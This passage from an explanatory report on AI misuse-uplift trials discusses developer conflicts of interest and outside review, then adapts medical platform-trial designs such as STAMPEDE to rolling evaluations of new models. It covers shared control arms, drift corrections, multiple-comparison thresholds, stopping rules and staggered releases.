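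A developer that runs its own trial has a conflict of interest. It chooses the task, the threshold and the size of the trial, and it decides whether a new model needs one. In 2025 Anthropic hired Deloitte to grade the plans, which removed one opportunity for bias but left the others. The stricter safeguards on Opus 4 show that a developer can act on an unwelcome result, but outsiders can't tell how often developers do so because they can't count the trials that companies never report.

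*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agreed that the model had probably not crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping experts develop new chemical or biological weapons. But the reviewers noted that this conclusion depended heavily on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final checkpoint to test for other risks, such as those from AI acting on its own, but disclosed no comparable outside check of its chemical and biological claims.

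The reviewers want an independent assessor to see all the unpublished data, ask questions and publish its own conclusions. SecureBio has done something similar for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Such a review can begin as soon as the data exist, so it need not delay a launch much. However, it cannot fix a trial that was too small or was designed to answer the wrong question.

A trial is more independent if an outside team also designs and runs it. Even then, a team that relies on a company's goodwill for early access to its next model has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Negotiating each trial separately makes this worse, because the company can offer less favourable terms after an embarrassing result, and it also takes time. A standing agreement could settle access, minimum testing time, the fixed version and publication rights for several years, leaving only the checkpoint name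 and dates to fill in for each new model.

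## Adding new models to a trial that is already running

A team that runs a separate trial of each model has to recruit a new control arm every time, even if access has been agreed for years ahead. A rolling trial, which medical researchers call a platform trial, avoids some of that work by comparing each new model with one shared control arm.

### How a prostate cancer trial does it

STAMPEDE, a trial of treatments for advanced prostate cancer, enrolled its first patient in October 2005. Men in the control arm received standard hormone therapy, and men in five other arms received it plus one or two more drugs. *Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) describes how the trial closed two of these arms and opened a new one without stopping.

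The protocol set three interim checks. To pass, a drug had to keep the rate at which the disease progressed or killed patients below 100% of the control arm's rate at the first check, 92% at the second and 89% at the third. At the 2011 check, the rate for patients on celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, was 98% of the control arm's. On 6 April the trial's steering committee decided to close both arms that included the drug, and by that afternoon the computer had stopped assigning patients to them. Nobody had to approve the change because the protocol already allowed it.

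In November 2011, the trial added abiraterone, a new hormone drug. Formal talks with the manufacturer had begun 20 months earlier, but less than four months passed between the final protocol and the first patient. On launch day, 83 of 104 hospitals had permission to start. The team planned to compare men on abiraterone with only those control patients who joined from that day on.

Sydes and colleagues estimated the administrative cost of adding the arm at tens of thousands of pounds, and expected a further comparison to cost about 60% as much as a separate trial. These estimates are not independent, because they ran STAMPEDE. Other teams have also used the design successfully on a large scale. The review *Platform trials* reports that REMAP-CAP, a trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, has tested more than 66 interventions on over 14,000 patients.

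A platform trial can also attract few treatments to test. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* describes Precision Promise, a pancreatic cancer trial that attracted only two experimental drugs between 2020 and 2024. A rolling trial of AI models would face the same risk if developers were reluctant to hand over their models.

### The same steps with AI models

A laboratory could run a rolling uplift trial as follows:

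1. A model enters as a new arm once it meets the conditions of the reusable protocol.
2. A computer randomly assigns each new participant to one of the arms open that week, including the control arm. People already in the trial stay where they are.
3. The model's arm closes when it has enough participants, or earlier if the results meet a rule that the team set in advance.
4. The control arm stays open as long as any model's arm does.
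5. The team compares each model with the control participants who enrolled while that model's arm was open.

Control participants who enrol in the same period as a model's users are its concurrent controls. Those who enrolled before the model was added are its non-concurrent controls.

An independent committee should review the interim results, as in STAMPEDE, so that neither the research team nor a developer can react to an early trend. STAMPEDE also timed its checks by counting events in the control arm, so the organizers could predict the date of the next check without seeing how any drug was doing. An uplift trial could similarly schedule a check for when a set number of control participants have finished.

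### What a shared control arm saves

Detecting a rise of 15 percentage points from Active Site's control rate takes 84 people per arm, or 168 in all. Four separate trials therefore need 672 people, half of them in control arms. One trial with 63 people for each of four models and 126 shared controls needs only 378. The precision of a comparison depends on the sum of one over the size of each arm, and this is the same in both cases:

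$$\frac{1}{84}+\frac{1}{84}=\frac{1}{63}+\frac{1}{126}$$

The margins of error match exactly only if results vary equally in both arms. With success rates of 6.6% and 21.6%, the 95% margin of error on the uplift is about 11 percentage points in the shared trial and 10 in a separate one.

The control arm is larger than the others because every comparison uses it. STAMPEDE also began with two control patients for each patient in an experimental arm.

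A shared trial also lets the team compare models with one another more precisely. In separate trials, the fairest way to compare two models is to subtract one uplift from the other, which combines the uncertainty of four arms. In a shared trial, the team can compare the two groups of users directly, and with these numbers the variance is a third lower. *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (2021) treats such comparisons as a separate benefit of platform trials. STAMPEDE was not set up to make them, and *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* points out that the trial would therefore not show which of two successful drugs was better. Developers will often want such comparisons, for instance between a new model and the one it replaces, or between the same model with and without safeguards.

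However, the full saving requires all four models to be in the trial at once. The table assumes that they are all available from the beginning and that the laboratory has 153 places, the number of participants Active Site had in 2025. With an eight-week task and every place in use, about 19 people can start each week. The waiting times don't include the analysis.

| Models tested at once | People per model | Controls per group of models | Total for four models | Wait for the first result | Wait for the last result |
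|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 84 | 84 | 672 | 17 weeks | 43 weeks |
| Two | 72 | 102 | 492 | 21 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Four | 63 | 126 | 378 | 28 weeks | 28 weeks |

Testing the models together takes fewer participants and finishes all four sooner, but it delays the first result by 11 weeks because each model gets only a sixth of the new participants. An empty laboratory could start nearly everyone on the same day and produce a result on one model in about eight weeks. In a rolling trial, participants can be assigned to a new model only as places come free. For eight-week tasks, this design would therefore reduce the number of participants needed to test many models, but it would not shorten the turnaround for any one of them.

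Tasks on a screen are a better fit. If each person needs only a day and the team recruits online, it could add a model on Monday and have all the participants for that model by the end of the week.

### Drift

Drift can skew the results of a rolling trial that reuses controls from earlier periods, which teams may want to do because they have already paid for them. Drift is a change over time in how well people do for reasons unrelated to the model being tested.

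Suppose 6.6% of the control arm succeeds in the first period and 12% in the second. A new model enters in the second period, and 20% of its users succeed. The model adds 8 percentage points over the concurrent controls. Comparing it with the first-period controls would give 13.4 points, because that figure includes the 5.4-point drift in the control arm's success rate.

Drift can also make a model with no effect look dangerous. *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* (Lee and Wason, 2020) simulated trials in which everyone's results improved over time, and found that using all the controls, including earlier ones, could raise the false alarm rate above its intended level. With the success rates above, suppose a model with no effect has 63 users and 126 controls, half of them from the earlier period. The chance of wrongly concluding that the model helps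 rises from 2.5% to roughly 8%.

In medical trials, drift can come from improved standard care, a changing mix of patients, the seasons, or staff who get better at their jobs. Uplift trials have most of these problems and several more. Participants know more about AI each year, students are easier to recruit in summer, and details of the task may leak.

Drift can make comparisons with earlier controls exaggerate or understate uplift. They exaggerate it if people with ordinary tools do better over time. But people who have come to rely on chatbots may do worse when they have to work without them. If control success fell from 12% to 6.6%, using the earlier controls would make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

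A trial can have this problem even if it uses only concurrent controls. Suppose a model has no effect, and its arm stays open while success in every arm rises from 6.6% to 12%. Early on, 40 people join its arm and 40 join the control arm. Later, when other models have entered, 20 join its arm and 80 join the control arm. Overall, 8.4% of the model's users succeed, compared with 10.2% of the controls, so the model seems to do harm. This happens because a larger share of the controls joined in the later period, when success rates were higher. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* notes that this risk arises whenever the ratio between arms changes, and that the usual remedy is to account for the period in the analysis. The simplest way to do this is to compare people within each period and then combine the results.

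### Correcting for drift

Statisticians have tried to keep the benefit of earlier controls while removing the drift. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, studied a trial with two periods, in which one treatment is present throughout and another enters in the second period. The treatment that is present throughout shows how much results have drifted, and the analysis adds that change to the old controls. The estimate of control success in the second period is

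$$C_2^{*} = (1-w)\,C_2 + w\,(C_1 + A_2 - A_1)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the control arm's average results in the two periods, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the older treatment's, and $w$ is the weight on the old controls.

Suppose success with an older AI model rises from 15% to 20.4%, the same 5.4-point rise as in the control arm. The corrected figure for the old controls is then 6.6 + 5.4 = 12%, and the new model's uplift is still 8 points. If success with the older model rises only to 17%, the corrected figure is 8.6%. Giving the old controls a weight of 0.25 then produces an estimated control success rate of 11.15% and an uplift of 8.85 points, which is 0.85 points too high.

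A weight of 0.25 applies when the control arm and the older treatment have equal numbers in both periods. It reduces the variance of the estimate of control success by 25%. The variance of the uplift estimate falls by less, because the new model's results are as uncertain as before. If the new arm is twice the size of each of the other groups, the reduction is about 17%, equivalent to having 20% more participants. The gain is larger for arms that enter late, as *Developing generic templates to shape the future* notes, since more old controls have built up by then.

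The correction assumes that drift affects every arm equally. For yes-or-no endpoints, Bofill Roig and colleagues define "equally" in terms of odds, and they show that equal changes on another scale don't guarantee the intended rate of false alarms. For example, a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12% multiplies the odds of success by 1.93. The same multiplier would raise the success rate of users of the older model from 15% to 25.4%, whereas adding the same 5.4 percentage points would raise it to only 20.4%.

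Other versions of the correction relax different assumptions. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) describes one kind that divides the trial into many short periods and treats neighbouring periods as similar. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) compares several methods in simulations with 250 people in each experimental arm. An uplift trial with 63 people per model, few of whom succeed, would have far less information to estimate the drift.

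Medical statisticians disagree about whether to use earlier controls. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a literature review, describes "much discussion and controversy." Bofill Roig and colleagues think the gain in efficiency can outweigh the risk of bias, especially when samples are small. Lee and Wason advise against using earlier controls where a trial must strictly limit false alarms, but accept that they may help if the drift is small enough.

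The case for using earlier controls is weaker in uplift trials than in medicine, because much of the drift will not affect the arms equally. If search engines add AI features, the control arm benefits more than people who already have a chatbot. If participants become more skilled with AI, the AI arms benefit more. It is more reasonable to assume equal effects for changes such as better safety training or an easier scoring standard. A team should therefore base its main result on concurrent controls, report the corrected estimate next to it, and give the concurrent controls more weight if the two disagree.

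Keeping an older model in the trial as new ones enter makes this correction possible. It also helps show how much of any improvement in results comes from better models and how much from more skilled users.

### Testing many models

The more models a trial tests, the more likely it is to produce a false alarm. If a team runs independent tests at the 5% level on eight models that have no effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). Half of these false alarms would suggest that a model makes people worse at the task, so the chance that at least one of the eight models falsely looks dangerous is lower, at 18%.

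The tests in a rolling trial are not independent, because they share controls. Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues (2020), in *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*, found that this makes little difference to the overall chance of a false alarm. For two drugs, each tested at the 2.5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm was 4.5% if the arms were equal in size and shared all their controls, and about 5% if they shared none. But sharing controls makes errors more likely to occur together. If the control arm happens to contain unusually weak participants, every model tested in that period will look more dangerous than it is.

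The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by eight and test each model at 0.625%. To keep 80% power in a two-arm comparison, the team would then need 137 people per arm instead of 84.

Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues argue that a correction is often unnecessary. Nobody requires one when two companies test different drugs in separate trials, so it seems unfair to require one just because the drugs share a protocol. They see a case for correcting when the questions are closely related, such as when a trial tests several doses of one drug and any of them could support the same claim. By this reasoning, a trial of models from eight companies would not need a correction, though it might if it tested eight versions of one company's model.

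RAMPART, a kidney cancer trial, shows how to plan for an arm that may never be added. Reviewers wanted the overall risk of a false positive to stay at 2.5%, so the trial's designers set a significance level of 0.97% for each of three comparisons. If the third treatment isn't added, the level for the other two comparisons rises to 1.5%.

In a misuse trial with a fixed number of participants, correcting for multiple comparisons makes a dangerous model easier to miss. Suppose a trial tests eight models with 84 people per arm, and one model raises success by 15 points while the others have no effect. Testing at the 0.625% level instead of the 5% level lowers the chance of detecting the dangerous model from 80% to about 52%. It also lowers the expected number of harmless models that look dangerous from 0.18 to 0.02. On average, the correction adds 0.28 missed dangerous models and prevents about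 0.15 false alarms, so it makes sense only if a false alarm is nearly twice as bad as a miss.

With misuse, a miss is probably worse than a false alarm. A false alarm means that a developer keeps strict safeguards on a harmless model for some months and biologists face unnecessary refusals, whereas after a miss the developer may release a model that helps people do serious harm. But if fewer than about one in 14 models were dangerous, the correction would be worthwhile even if both errors were equally bad.

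A rolling trial can also handle false alarms well. If a model shows significant uplift, the team can keep that model's arm open and enrol another 63 people, while the developer turns on stricter safeguards as a precaution. A second positive result from new participants would be much stronger evidence than the first group's result passing a stricter threshold.

### Looking at the results early

A team that wants to check each model's results while its arm is still open can use an error-spending rule, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5% by allotting part of that risk to each check.

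Suppose the team tests the results once halfway through and once at the end. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, a common and cautious choice, it needs a P value below about 0.5% at the halfway point or below 4.8% at the end to raise the alarm. Under the Pocock rule, the threshold is about 2.9% both times. With 32 model users and 63 controls finished and a control rate of 6.6%, the team would raise the alarm at an observed gain of roughly 21 percentage points under O'Brien-Fleming and roughly 15 under Pocock. Designers of drug trials often prefer O'Brien-Fleming because it leaves the final test almost unchanged, but a misuse trial is meant to give early warning, so there is more reason to use Pocock.

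Error-spending rules also let a team change the dates of its checks, for example to fit a developer's launch. The committee must not choose a date because of results it has already seen.

Medical trials also often stop early because a treatment doesn't seem to work, but copying STAMPEDE's rule for this would be dangerous in a misuse trial. With three interim checks and a final analysis, STAMPEDE had an 83% chance of correctly identifying a drug that worked as well as its designers hoped, so it would miss about one such drug in six. A similar rule in a misuse trial would clear about one in six models that have the effect the trial is designed to detect. A team could still close an arm early to free places for other models, but it should then report the result as inconclusive unless the upper end of the confidence interval is already below the uplift it has agreed to tolerate.

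The eight-week task limits how many participants any early check can spare. In the laboratory with 19 new participants a week and four models, about three people a week start with each model. Half of an arm has finished by week 18, but 57 of its 63 participants have started by then, so stopping would spare only six. The check would still give a warning ten weeks before the last participant finishes.

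STAMPEDE partly avoided such delays by using an intermediate outcome, the time until the disease progressed, instead of waiting for deaths. Royston, Barthel and colleagues (2011), in *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines*, explain that an intermediate outcome is typically on the causal pathway to the final one. In a laboratory trial, the intermediate outcome could be completing an early task such as growing cells. But it took 31 days for half of Active Site's AI arm to complete even that task, so a check at four weeks would have few completions to count.

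Some platform trials also change the odds of assignment as results come in, so that more patients get the treatment that seems to work best. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) describes this as a common feature. Changing the odds would do little in a trial with eight-week tasks, because most participants would have started before the odds changed. It would also create the shifting ratios that make drift harder to handle. It could work in a persuasion trial, where results arrive within minutes.

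### Search engines, retired models and shared rooms

In a rolling trial, the control condition can change. The team can block AI features in search, as Active Site did, so that the control arm stays comparable from year to year. But this control becomes less realistic as AI spreads, and blocking every feature gets harder. The team can instead let the control arm use whatever an ordinary person would have that month. STAMPEDE took this second approach when outside trials showed that radiotherapy helped some of its patients, and the trial added it to standard care.

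Updating the control condition to match ordinary tools can hide a growing danger. Suppose control success rises from 7% to 15% and then to 30%, and the newest model always adds ten percentage points. The measured uplift stays the same, but the share of novices who succeed with the model more than doubles, from 17% to 40%. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that shifting reference points like this create a "boiling frog" problem. A rolling trial should therefore publish the success rate in each arm as well as the uplift, and perhaps give a small group the original, restricted tools.

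A developer may also withdraw a model before its arm is full. With four models in the trial, each arm takes about 20 weeks to fill, and the last participant needs another eight weeks to finish, so the developer would have to keep the model running unchanged for more than six months. If it withdrew the model after 30 people had finished, the 95% margin of error around a 15-point gain would be about 16 points even with 60 controls, and the trial could not rule out that the model had no effect.

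If participants have already started using the old model, the trial should not move them to its successor and still count them as users of the old one. Those who have been assigned but haven't started could be randomized again. STAMPEDE offered this to seven men who had only just joined a celecoxib arm, and five accepted.

Sharing a laboratory is harder when people arrive every week. In the 2025 trial everyone started together, but in a rolling trial someone in their first week might work next to someone in their eighth. Newcomers could pick up techniques from more experienced participants rather than from a model, which would usually make the arms look more alike. Users of a weaker model could also copy advice from a neighbour with a stronger one. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested separating groups through staggered schedules. A rolling trial could start people in monthly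 groups and give each group its own room or shift, but this would delay the testing of new models by up to a month.

Participants' expectations can also change during a trial. Bofill Roig and colleagues warn that in a platform trial of depression treatments, patients' hopes may depend on how likely they are to get a placebo and which promising drugs have just entered the trial. Something similar could happen when a famous new model joins an uplift trial. Control participants who had hoped to use it may give up sooner, which would exaggerate the uplift of every model in the trial. Hiding the models' names would help, but control participants would still know they have no AI.

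### Whether anyone has tried it

No AI uplift trial appears to have used this design. METR describes a continuous trial, but only as a suggestion. Two trials have used parts of the design. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial compared Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with a single control group, but it added neither model partway through. Active Site added two models to a running trial, but only as extra tools for its existing AI arm.

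METR argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, but a separate result for each model requires separate users. The 2025 trial cost $12,400 per participant, so adding a model with 63 users would cost up to about $780,000, even with the controls already in place. The actual cost would be lower because a running laboratory has already paid for its equipment and design, but it would still be substantial.

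A sensible first attempt would use short computer tasks, which cost much less than a laboratory trial. The team could find out how large drift is, whether developers keep models unchanged, and how well the stopping rules work. It could then decide whether to use the design for eight-week tasks.

### Learning from staggered releases

When a company gives a new product to some users before others, researchers can compare the two groups while the second waits. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that this opportunity is underused, and that it is cheap because companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once anyway.

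Suppose a company releases a coding assistant in one region in March and in another in May. In the first region, the share of programmers who finish a standard task within an hour rises from 50% to 62% between February and April. In the second, it rises from 48% to 53% without the new assistant. The estimated uplift is 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. The second region is a concurrent control, so subtracting its change removes drift that affects both regions equally.

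This works only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The order of release should depend on something unrelated to the users, such as where the company has spare computers. If paying customers get the model first, the comparison may mostly reflect their greater skill or motivation. Programmers in the second region might also switch to a competitor's new model while they wait. A company could remove much of the doubt by choosing the order at random.

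Staggered releases can't replace misuse trials. Researchers can't observe how many people in each region get further with a biological weapon, and by the time they have any results the model is already public. One group may also get access only days before the next, which is too short a gap for an eight-week task. Staggered releases are better suited to questions about ordinary work, such as whether a model helps programmers, or helps students with routine laboratory exercises. For the laboratory exercises, a university could give different classes access in different months to get a rough idea of whether a new model warrants a full trial.
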